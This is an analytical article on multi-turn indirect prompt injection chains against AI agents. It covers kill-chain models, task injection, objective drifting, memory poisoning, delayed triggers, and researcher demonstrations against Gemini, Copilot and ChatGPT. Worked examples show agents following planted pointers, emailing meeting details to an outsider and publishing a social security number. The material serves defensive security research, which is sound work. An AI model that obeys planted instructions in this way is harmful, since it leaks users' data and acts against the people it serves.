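# Multi-turn indirect prompt injection chains: how they work, why security teams struggle to build and test them, and what this means for guardrails

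## What is a multi-turn indirect prompt injection chain?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a mail program and reading the results until it finishes a task. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as an email, web page, file or database record. In a multi-turn chain, the outsider spreads the attack over several agent steps, planted texts or sessions, and the attack succeeds only if the pieces work in sequence. Each piece can look harmless on its own, so a filter that examines each text separately may find nothing wrong.

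### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies to the user.

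A step is one tool call and the result it returns, and the returned content is an observation. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and, according to Bolin, may include hundreds of tool calls. An agent can therefore read a lot of text written by other people when its user has typed only one sentence.

The prompt also grows with each step. Codex keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one, and each new turn begins with the history of earlier turns. Codex substitutes a shorter version only when the record is about to outgrow the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule as cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ, where c is the context, τ is the agent's record of decisions, actions and observations, and ⊕ means "append". If an outsider gets text into the second observation, the model therefore sees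 it again at the third step and every later one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model can obey instructions hidden in a web page because it does not reliably separate instructions from data. David C compares this problem with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed value separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden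 a request for approval, the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's request as one text. David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in a role tag, such as "system", "user" or "tool". They train models to give system text the most authority and to use tool text as information without obeying it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well these tags register inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to recover the tag. Because the wording never varied, the probes could learn only the trace left by the tag itself. The researchers then ran the probes on a short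 conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, that style determined whether they registered as reasoning, regardless of the tags. The average probability was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags.

Ye and colleagues found similar confusion in models other than the one in the gardening conversation, and attacks succeeded more often when the confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but a rewriting experiment provides better evidence of cause. When the researchers rephrased their attack texts to keep the argument but remove the imitated style, success on a single attempt fell from 61% to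 10%. Role tags are therefore a weak boundary, and planted text can gain some of a user's authority by sounding like a user.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Willison (2022) then named this kind of attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, and anticipated injections that work in stages and injections that persist through an application's memory.

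Direct and indirect injection differ in who the attacker is. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the direct attacker as the system's primary user, who adds instructions that compete with the developer's. The indirect attacker is a third party who controls a resource that the system reads, and the user is often the victim. A direct attacker also has to enter the instructions each time, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

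Jailbreaking means getting a model past a refusal. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, a habit that Willison (2024) complained of. Brodt and colleagues, who divide a full attack into seven stages, treat injection as the entry of the attacker's text into the context and jailbreaking as a separate stage that the attacker may not need. For example, an assistant that forwards mail all day has no trained reluctance to forward one more message, even if an attacker requested it. A model's record of refusing dangerous requests is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a planted request for something routine. NIST uses the terms inconsistently, defining a jailbreak as a direct attack but also listing jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. It is safer to ask who wrote the hostile text and where the model encountered it than to rely on the label.

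### Four meanings of "multi-turn"

Researchers apply "multi-turn" to at least four arrangements, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

"Multi-turn" often refers to attacks in which the user is the attacker. The user sends a series of innocent-looking messages, adjusting each to the model's last reply, until the model produces something it would have refused at the outset. NIST credits an attack named Crescendo with introducing this method. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, for attacks on agents over long runs. It includes two attack types of this sort. In "intent hijacking" a malicious user talks the agent into a forbidden task, and in "tool chaining" the user has it carry out a series of individually harmless tool calls.

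None of this is indirect injection. There is no outsider and no planted text, and the attacker sees every reply before writing the next message, which the author of a poisoned web page usually cannot do. Yet much of the evidence that people quote for the danger of multi-turn attacks concerns exactly this case. When Jiang and colleagues assert that attacks over several interactions are much more effective than single-step injection, the three studies they cite are all studies of conversational jailbreaks. (They also tested planted text themselves, and chains did better than single payloads on most models.)

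"Multi-turn" can also describe one planted text that sets off several steps. For example, the agent reads a poisoned email, then searches the mailbox, opens a file and sends a message. The text stays in the context, so it can take effect later. Wen and colleagues tested how the attack's success depends on when the agent first meets the payload, using an agent without defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In runs of four steps, the attack succeeded 60.53% of the time when the agent met the payload at the first step, 15.38% at the second, 5.88% at the third and zero at the fourth. They attribute the difference to repeated exposure. Part of it may instead arise because an agent that meets the payload in the last observation of a run has no later tool call in which to obey it.

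An attacker can also plant several texts that the agent reads one after another. Greshake and colleagues described the simplest version, in which a small injection makes the model fetch a larger one from elsewhere. Other attacks rely on the texts' cumulative effect. In the "objective drifting" attacks of Jiang and colleagues, a shopping agent told to buy cheaply reads product descriptions and search results that each lean slightly towards some other aim, such as a preferred brand. A third approach splits the instruction itself. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides one instruction into two incomplete fragments and adds a cue that prompts the agent to combine them. It excludes versions in which a fragment or the cue contains the full instruction. In the basic design, all three pieces are in one long document, but the attack could also succeed with the fragments in separate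 tool outputs, in which case no single observation contains the whole request.

Finally, the effect may reach a later session through memory. Many agents save notes about their users and retrieve them weeks later. In the "memory poisoning" attacks of Jiang and colleagues, hidden text in routine content enters memory as a supposed user preference, and the agent later acts on it in a task it would otherwise have declined. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm, separating those that finish within one model call, those that finish within one session and those that cross into a later session. Cross-session attacks are difficult for defenders because the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory, the harm begins with an ordinary read, and neither session's log contains both.

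A chain of indirect injections can take any of the three forms that start from planted text, or combine them. It is a chain because a later step, text or session has to build on an earlier one before the attacker gets anything.

### A run in symbols

Jiang and colleagues give a notation that makes these distinctions exact. They write a run as a sequence of quadruples,

⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩

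where p is the user's prompt, a the agent's action (a tool call, say), o the observation that comes back and r the agent's response to the user. The full record is also known as the trajectory. An attacker wants the agent to carry out some malicious task T*. A malicious user pursues T* by replacing some of the prompts p with hostile prompts p*. An attacker in the environment cannot touch the prompts, and replaces some of the observations o with hostile observations o*, chosen so that the resulting actions together accomplish T*.

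Suppose a user asks an agent to find a restaurant for a team lunch and enter it in the calendar. A prankster can edit the restaurant's website and a document linked from it. The prankster's goal, T*, is to get a pineapple into the title of the calendar entry.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁: open the restaurant's web page | o₁*: the page, with a planted remark that group menus are in a linked document |
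| 2 | a₂: open the document | o₂*: the menus, with a planted remark that organisers mark group lunches with a pineapple |
| 3 | a₃: create the calendar entry, pineapple included | o₃: the calendar's confirmation |

The user wrote only p₁, so p₂ and p₃ are empty, and the only response is r₃, which says that lunch is in the calendar. The "multi-turn" chain therefore fits inside a single user turn. The prankster replaced two of the three observations. Without the remark in o₁*, the agent has no reason to open the document, so it never sees the remark in o₂*. Separate checks on the web page and the document find only a pointer to some menus and a harmless labelling habit. A single payload would have put the whole request on the restaurant's page, where one check could have caught it.

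Wen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage that planted text can do, and the lunch example includes both. Opening the document is a change of control flow, because the agent makes a call it would not otherwise have made. Adding the pineapple is a change of data flow, because the agent was going to create a calendar entry anyway, but the prankster altered what went into it. To extend the prank across sessions, the prankster would need the agent to save the labelling habit as a preference. The agent would then add the pineapple to next month's lunch in a run where every observation was clean.

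### Guardrails, success rates and adaptive attackers

A guardrail is a check outside the model's own training that screens inputs, observations, tool calls or outputs. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text is therefore a defence but not a guardrail. Guardrails differ in what they examine. The defences that Jiang and colleagues tried include Llama Guard, which classifies prompts as hostile or not, and a detector built on the language model DeBERTa, which looks for malicious instructions in the text that tools return. Wen and colleagues survey other systems that apply a policy to each tool call or examine the record of the run step by step. For chains, it matters a lot how much of the trajectory a guardrail reads at once. In the lunch example, a detector that reads one observation at a time works from different evidence than a monitor that reads all three steps.

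The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Jiang and colleagues count only cases in which the agent fully carried out the malicious objective, so a chain that fails at the last step scores the same as one the agent ignored from the start. The rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Real attempts are seldom independent, but more attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success. AgentLAB allows the attacker between 5 and 20 "attack turns", depending on the attack type. These turns count the attacker's moves, which need not match the user's exchanges with the agent.

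An adaptive attacker, human or automated, revises the attack after seeing how the target responds. Lee and colleagues automate this with two additional language models. One scores each run from 1 to 9 for partial progress, or 10 for success, and explains what went wrong. The other uses that feedback to rewrite the fragments and the cue. For this to work, the attacker must be able to run the target agent repeatedly beforehand and inspect its tool calls. That is far more access than being able to edit a web page, although a security team testing its own agent would have it. Adaptivity is separate from length, since an attacker can refine a single payload over many attempts, or plant a long chain once and never revise it. Comparing an adaptive chain with a fixed single payload changes both, so the result cannot show how much of the difference is due to the chain.

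## How does a chain turn planted text into a harmful action?

Planted text does harm only by changing how an agent uses its tools. In a chain, the attacker needs several such changes, each setting up the next. Security researchers have modeled the whole attack in stages, from the first planted text to the final damage. Benchmark builders have defined specific mechanisms that move an agent from one step to another.

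### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. The idea comes from conventional computer security, where Lockheed Martin published a version in 2011. Brodt and colleagues adapt it to what they call promptware, prompts that work like malware inside an application built on a language model. Their seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective.

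Initial access begins when the attacker plants the text and ends when the text enters the agent's context. A poisoned calendar invitation, for example, does not complete this stage until the agent reads the calendar. This stage also includes disguising the text. Attackers have written instructions in the same colour as the page background so that people overlook them, and encoded instructions so that filters miss them.

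Privilege escalation normally means gaining the rights of a more powerful account. An agent has no such accounts to take over, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking, which means getting the agent to do something it would otherwise refuse because of the model's training or the developer's instructions.

In this model, reconnaissance comes after entry, whereas in a conventional attack the intruder surveys the target before breaking in. The planted text directs the agent to look up which files, tools and connected services it can reach, and the language model uses the results to choose the next move. Someone who poisons a public web page does not know which applications will read it, so the first chance to learn what an agent can do is when it reads the page. An attacker who writes for one known product can plan every step in advance and does not need this kind of reconnaissance.

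Another model, NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, keeps the traditional order. It has five stages (recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact) and a loop for attacks that spread or whose goals change. In the recon stage, the attacker probes the application from outside by reading its documentation and provoking errors. The two models use "reconnaissance" for different activities, and an attack can include both. Outside probing would appear as odd inputs from the attacker, and promptware reconnaissance as tool calls in the victim's session.

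Persistence allows planted text to act again after the first reading. In what Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent persistence, the text stays in a mailbox, calendar or document store and takes effect whenever a search retrieves it. In the retrieval-independent form, the text is stored in the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. Many poisoned emails meet the retrieval-dependent definition without further effort from the attacker, because a mailbox keeps most of the email it receives.

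Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to an agent that is already compromised. It requires a persistent instruction to fetch text from a place the attacker can edit, and an agent that can reach that place. In a demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024, a poisoned web page made the assistant save a memory that directed it to check a public page for new instructions in each new conversation. The attacker could then change the attack by editing that page, without planting anything in the victim's path again. Brodt and colleagues say this stage is impossible without persistence, but the persistence can be brief. They also count an attack on Microsoft Copilot in which it lasted for a single session.

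Lateral movement is the spread from one agent, application or user to others. On one device, text planted in a calendar can trigger a command to the tool that controls the lights. Between devices, an email assistant can copy the planted text into outgoing mail, which the recipients' assistants then read. Actions on objective are the resulting damage, such as stolen data, an unauthorised payment or hostile code running on the user's machine. The agent's permissions limit how much damage is possible. For data theft, Brodt and colleagues repeat the three preconditions that Willison named the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally.

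They describe the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and accept that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once. The boundaries between stages are unclear even in their own coding of an attack on Google's Gemini assistant, in which a poisoned calendar invitation led the assistant to start a video call after the user said thanks. In their table of incidents, they classify the delay until the user's thanks as privilege escalation. Elsewhere they treat the same delay as a way of evading defences during initial access, and in an appendix they attribute the escalation to a false role that the attacker gave the model.

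The number of stages is also a poor measure of how far an attacker has divided a request. The Gemini attack passed through five stages, the highest number in Brodt and colleagues' table of thirty-six incidents and studies. Yet the invitation's title contained the trigger, the tool and the address to open, so a filter reading only the title could have found the whole request. The stage model is more useful for deciding where to put defences. They advise defenders to assume that initial access will succeed and to concentrate on breaking the chain afterwards.

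### Task injection

The kill chain barely explains why an agent would go along with the attack. AgentLAB, by Jiang and colleagues, explains this in more detail. Three of its five attack types start from planted text. In one of these, called task injection, the agent completes the user's task and also carries out the attacker's.

Suppose the user's task T requires the tool calls a, and the attacker's task T* requires the calls a*. A conventional payload demands a* outright, usually in emphatic terms. According to Jiang and colleagues, agents tend to reject such demands because they have nothing to do with T, and the emphatic tone makes them easy to recognise. (Three of the six models they tested nevertheless obeyed a payload of this sort more than half the time.) In task injection the attacker inserts intermediate calls, â, so that the agent proceeds

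a → â → a*

The intermediate calls are typically searches. An agent often has good reason to look for more information, and the information it finds can supply a reason for a*. The attacker therefore plants two kinds of text: ô, which prompts the search, and o*, which prompts the final action. Jiang and colleagues have a language model, A, write both:

ô = A(T, a, â)

o* = A(T, T*, a, â, a*)

The first formula contains neither T* nor a*, so the model writes the opening text without any information about the attacker's goal, and that text is very unlikely to reveal it. Both formulas contain the user's task T, so the attacker has to know what the user will ask for, or guess it well. A security team running its own test knows the task, but a stranger who edits a web page may not.

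In one worked example, a user asks an agent to read a web page. The attacker has added a false statement to the page that the agent must first find two reference codes, one in a colleague's inbox and one on another site. In the inbox, a second planted text presents the codes as part of an official policy. On the other site, which the attacker controls, the agent finds a fake error message. The supposed fix is to invite a person to the company's Slack workspace, add them to a channel and then remove them, which the agent does.

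The search for the codes plausibly connects reading a page to managing Slack accounts. But the last text names the tools and their arguments, and the planted texts imitate the markers that separate speakers in the model's input. A detector that read only the last text would have plenty of signs of an attack to find. An attacker who splits an attack can more easily make each piece look innocent, but splitting alone doesn't do this.

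### Objective drifting

Objective drifting keeps the agent on a single task but uses many mild texts to change the standard by which it carries that task out. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a thrifty shopping agent whose user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt in a particular size and colour for less than $70. Without planted text, the agent bought one for $13.71, the lowest price it had seen. The researchers then added three remarks to the search results and four to a product page, all favouring premium goods, and the agent bought a $49.99 version. Its "frugality score" fell from 1.0 to 0.22. These scores are consistent with a scale that runs from 0 for the highest price shown ($59.99) to 1 for the lowest.

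In the second run, the agent made only the kinds of calls the user had authorised. It searched, opened a product page and bought a shirt within the budget, so a guardrail that looks for forbidden actions would have found none. The damage is visible only when this run is compared with a clean one, which an ordinary shopper never has.

Persuasion is also hard to distinguish from attack. Praise for an expensive shirt is advertising, and an agent that compares products should probably give some weight to claims about durability. It is more clearly an attack when the attacker poses as the user or the user's employer. AgentLAB's attacker does both, with false clarifications of the user's preferences and invented purchasing policies. It also sometimes directly commands the agent to ignore cost, which is a conventional injection. The category therefore mixes gradual influence with direct instruction,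 so a successful attack in it doesn't necessarily show that the agent drifted.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning puts time between the planted text and the harm, because the agent stores a false preference in one session and acts on it in another. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gives the process in two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the trajectory of that session, and U is the update the system makes to its memory when the session ends. At the start of a session, the retrieval method ρ uses the user's new request xₜ to select stored material cₜ, which the system adds to the request before the model begins to reason. Text that the agent reads in session 1 can therefore affect it through memory only from session 2 onward. By then the email or web page may no longer be visible, and the false preference appears beside the user's own words.

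In the example from Jiang and colleagues, the agent reads three remarks, in an email, a code comment and a product description, that each record a supposed habit of uploading or publishing files. The agent later receives a request to post every line of a text file as a tweet, and one line contains a social security number. The agent would otherwise have protected the number, but the retrieved memories make unfiltered publishing look like the user's normal practice, so it posts the number. The planted text contains no command to publish a social security number. The false memories only remove a precaution, and the attack works when a later request requires that precaution.

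This makes the attack hard to notice but unreliable. If ρ selects memories by their similarity to the request, a false habit about uploads will probably have no effect when the user is booking a restaurant. Planted text is certain to become active again only in assistants that add the whole memory to every conversation, though Brodt and colleagues attribute this guarantee to long-term memory in general.

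Getting the planted text stored is also difficult. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that memory systems discard material that seems unimportant and split unrelated statements into separate entries. This can separate an instruction from the trigger meant to activate it, so that retrieving one does not retrieve the other. The attacker in that work speaks to the agent in conversation, but the same processing would apply to any planted text that goes through such a system. These difficulties do not make storage impossible. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used outside content to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store fabricated memories about their users.

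A harmful action some time after text is planted does not prove that memory caused it. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapt AgentLAB's attack types to agents for chemistry and materials research. They count a run as memory poisoning only if the record shows that the agent wrote the memory and later read it. For task injection, the record must show that the agent read the planted observation. Without that evidence, they do not attribute a similar final answer to the attack.

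### Delayed triggers and fixed plans

A delayed trigger is a planted instruction that takes effect only after a later message from the user. It needs no long-term memory, because the planted text stays in the conversation's context. Attackers use it against defences that become less strict when a new turn begins.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described an early case in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. A block stopped Gemini from opening a user's mail or documents in any turn in which it had read untrusted content. Rehberger planted an instruction in an email and made it apply to the user's next request. Gemini read the email in one turn without opening anything else. In the next turn, it searched the user's files and displayed a document the user had not asked for. The attack worked because the planted text stayed in the context after the first turn, when the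 block no longer applied.

In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger used the same delay to poison Gemini's memory. A user asked Gemini to summarise a document about Einstein. The document caused Gemini to include a conditional instruction in its summary, followed by a friendly question. When the user answered yes, Gemini saved false facts about the user. By then the instruction was part of Gemini's own reply, and the user's answer directly triggered the tool call.

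*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes a successful attack on a more elaborate system. Gemini used a central model, the orchestrator, to plan each task and assign the parts to specialised agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Those agents could not start one another, and each kept its context private, passing only its output back to the orchestrator. The attack used that output to reach the home agent through the orchestrator. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the title of a poisoned invitation, which entered the orchestrator's context. When the user then said thanks, the orchestrator started the home agent, which switched on the boiler or opened the windows.

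The same weakness affects a well-known defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence plan-then-execute. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant plans two calls before it opens the calendar, one to read today's entries and one to email them to the boss's address. Text planted in the calendar can alter the body of the email, but it cannot add a third call or change the recipient.

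That protection covers only one plan. If x₁ is the user's first request and f is the planning step, the first plan is f(x₁), which contains nothing from outside. If the conversation continues with its history intact, the second plan is f(x₁, o₁*, r₁, x₂), which includes the poisoned observation o₁*. The attack enters between the two plans, even though the agent followed the first one exactly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues anticipate this danger with a general principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger consequential actions, and that the agent's outputs should not manipulate its future behaviour. Planning again over an uncleaned history breaks that principle.

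Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that waiting gives the attacker no advantage if the system withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. If the tools are withdrawn in time and stay withdrawn, the real agent is secure in the sense that it leaks nothing the reference agent would not also leak. Gemini's early block did not meet this condition, because it restored the tools in the next turn.

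It also matters when the agent loses its sending tool. If it reads an untrusted email and then a secret before losing the tool, an injected call can send the secret first. Removing the tool between the two reads protects the new secret, but the agent could still send private data it already held before the removal. Only removing the tool before the email arrives prevents both leaks.

This rule severely restricts an assistant, which cannot read an email and then send a reply. Dongol's security criterion does not reflect that loss, because the reference agent loses the same tools. The theorem covers only leaks, not actions such as opening a window, and it assumes that each injection produces a single call at a moment fixed in advance. It does not apply to agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along, as in the ordinary agent loop.

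Google later blocked delayed triggers in Gemini. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a way around the block. Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had fixed this bypass.

### A calendar task, step by step

Jiang and colleagues illustrate task injection with an agent that is supposed to add a calendar event, searches the user's email as an intermediate action, and then sends an unwanted message. The following version adds invented details to their outline.

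A user asks an agent to put a one-hour budget review in the calendar for Thursday afternoon. An outsider wants to know when the review will take place and who will attend. The outsider has already sent the user an invitation to a meeting on Thursday morning and a separate email. The agent can read and edit the calendar, search the mailbox and send mail without asking for confirmation.

The agent first reads Thursday's entries to find a free hour. The outsider's invitation is there among the real meetings, with a note that the arrangements for this week's budget reviews are in an email under a certain subject line. Checking the calendar is sensible, calendar entries often refer to emails, and the note contains no request. The chain continues only if the agent connects the note with the user's review instead of simply booking the first free hour.

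Suppose the agent searches the mailbox for the subject line. This too looks reasonable, because the user would presumably want the review to fit any existing arrangements. The search returns the outsider's email, which is laid out like a scheduling notice and asks organisers to confirm the time and attendees by writing to a coordinator's address. The attack now works only if the agent treats this stranger's request as part of the user's task. The attacker hopes an agent will do so more readily when it has found the notice through its own search.

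The agent then creates the event, and the calendar confirms it. The user asked for this, but it also settles the details the outsider wants. Finally, the agent emails the time and attendee list to the coordinator's address. People often send such messages after booking a meeting, and the agent has permission to send mail. The mail tool reports success, and the agent tells the user that the review is in the calendar.

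Any of the four calls could be part of a legitimate task, but the last one sends a message to an address that the agent took from a stranger's email. The agent looked for that email because of an invitation from the same stranger. To detect this, a guardrail has to connect the outgoing message with the first two observations.

With a single payload, the outsider would put the request for the message in the invitation itself. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) includes an example, a calendar event whose description ends with a to-do item specifying the recipient, subject and text of an email. The agent needs to read only that entry. A detector that reads it has the complete request and can flag an order to send mail as out of place in a meeting description.

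Less can go wrong with the single payload. In the chain, the agent must follow the pointer, accept the notice and send the message. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of these events, each given that the earlier ones have happened, the chain succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If a single payload works half the time, a chain of three equally reliable steps does better only if each step succeeds more than about 79% of the time (0.794³ ≈ 0.50). The attacker therefore gains from dividing the request only when the agent is much more likely to accept each part than the whole.

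A fixed plan would stop this chain at the second step. From the user's request alone, a planner would plan only two calls, one to read the calendar and one to create the event, so the outsider couldn't trigger an email search or an outgoing message. The outsider could rewrite the invitation as a delayed trigger that takes effect when the user's next message leads to a new plan. But in the demonstrations by Rehberger and by Nassi and colleagues, the attacker had to state both the condition and the action in one planted text, so a detector has the same chance of finding the whole request as it has with a single payload.

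## Have chains been used against deployed systems?

Security researchers have run chains against assistants from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. There is much less evidence that criminals use chains. Security companies have found malicious text on live websites, but most of it puts the attacker's whole request on one page, and the companies' reports do not identify anyone harmed by a chain.

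The evidence comes in three grades. A researcher's demonstration proves that an attack can work on a real product, usually against an account the researcher controls. Malicious text on a live website proves that somebody wants to manipulate agents, but not that any agent followed the text. A confirmed victim proves both that an attack can work and that somebody wants to carry it out. Researchers have published dozens of demonstrations, and searches of the web have found plenty of malicious text. The few reported losses either began with a direct message to the agent or have an uncertain cause.

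### Thirty-six cases from 2023 to 2026

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven-stage kill chain to thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They call the cases "prominent" and "popular" but give no rule for choosing them. Attacks become well known partly because they are elaborate, so such a list probably overstates how many stages a typical attack has. Brodt and colleagues also describe no procedure for deciding which stages a case includes, such as having two people label it independently. Their table gives only a short label for each stage they consider present.

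The paper's abstract gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one", but its introduction gives "at least fifteen". The rows of the paper's table add up to twenty-two, and fifteen is the number for the most recent period alone.

| Period | Cases | Average number of stages | Four or more stages | Four or more, ignoring retrieval-dependent persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
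| 2023 | 3 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3.75 | 7 | 5 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 3.95 | 15 | 12 |
| All | 36 | 3.78 | 22 | 17 |

Most of the growth in attack length came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. The first five-stage attack appeared in March 2024, and no later case has had more stages. The products attacked also changed. Seven of the twenty-one most recent cases involve coding assistants, which do not appear in the earlier years. A chatbot with no mailbox, memory or terminal gives an attacker few ways to persist or spread.

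All thirty-six cases include initial access and an action on objective, and all but three include privilege escalation, so most need only one more label to reach four stages. In five of the twenty-two cases, that label is retrieval-dependent persistence, which almost any stored email satisfies. Without it, the total falls to seventeen. Some of the privilege escalation labels are also doubtful. For EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Brodt and colleagues count the automatic mixing of retrieved content into the prompt as privilege escalation, although the stage is supposed to mean jailbreaking.

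Eighteen of the twenty-two cases target a named product, and the other four target a general class such as email assistants. Security researchers carried out all eighteen, and Johann Rehberger was responsible for seven. A fairly small number of people therefore produced the demonstrations, which cover many products. The table has no column for vendors' responses, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would still work.

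### Attacks that needed several dependent steps

The Morris II worm, the five-stage attack of March 2024, needed the victim to act twice. The attacker sent an email that used role-play to get an email assistant to follow its instructions. The email sat in the mailbox until the user asked the assistant to draft a new message. The assistant then retrieved the planted text, copied it into the draft and added private data. The data left and the text reached the next mailbox only when the user sent the draft. Brodt and colleagues describe the resulting spread as "sublinear". The attack targeted email assistants in general, so there is no single vendor's response to compare it with.

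Reprompt, which Varonis Threat Labs disclosed in January 2026, is closer to a full chain. It began with a Microsoft Copilot link that contained a prompt in its web address. When the victim clicked the link, that prompt made Copilot fetch another from the attacker's server, and then another, for as long as the session lasted. The attacker could choose each new instruction while the attack was running. A filter that examined the link could have checked only the first prompt, because the later ones did not yet exist. The prompts Copilot fetched were typical indirect injections, but the first was not, because the victim's own click submitted it. Among the thirty-six cases, Brodt and colleagues found only one other that could receive new instructions through prompts alone, the 2024 attack that made ChatGPT check a public page for commands.

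The calendar attack on Gemini by Nassi and colleagues also had several dependent steps, but the attacker planted only one text. Google needed a second fix after SafeBreach got around its first block on delayed triggers. Writing for Google's GenAI Security Team, Gavish (2026) said in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

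News reports often group injection chains with quite different attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July. One of the attacks used poisoned memory. Another, by Manifold Security, involved no planted text. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Any other extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This is an ordinary software flaw that the vendor can fix by checking the click, and it is not evidence about chains.

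Other summer reports are equally hard to count as examples. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that four of seven AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that trick the agent into handing over personal data, but this shows how common the weakness is, not how many steps an attacker needs. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) covers a threat model for memory poisoning from the security company Forcepoint. The threat model describes what attackers could do, not a recorded incident.

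### Malicious text on live websites

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each hit belonged naturally in its page, and reviewed the rest by hand. Most of the raw hits were in articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, but Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not give the counts.

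One site in that search used a modest chain. Its text lured AI readers to a second page, which sent them an endless stream of text that could waste their resources. Reading the first page alone did no harm.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, describes injection as "actively weaponized". Its examples include pages that try to make an agent delete a database, buy running shoes or send someone $5,000. But Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker apparently wanted, because it knows little about which techniques succeed. A crude command to wipe a computer therefore gets the highest rating, while Google judged a similar command unlikely to work. The two teams found similar material and disagree mainly about how worrying it is.

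Unit 42 found a single injected prompt on 75.8% of the affected pages. The remaining pages had more than one, but several prompts on a page do not by themselves make a chain. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, that all told an automated reviewer to approve the ad. If a filter caught one, another might get through, but none depended on another. Some attackers also split a command across several parts of a page's code, but an agent that reads the page receives all the parts in one observation.

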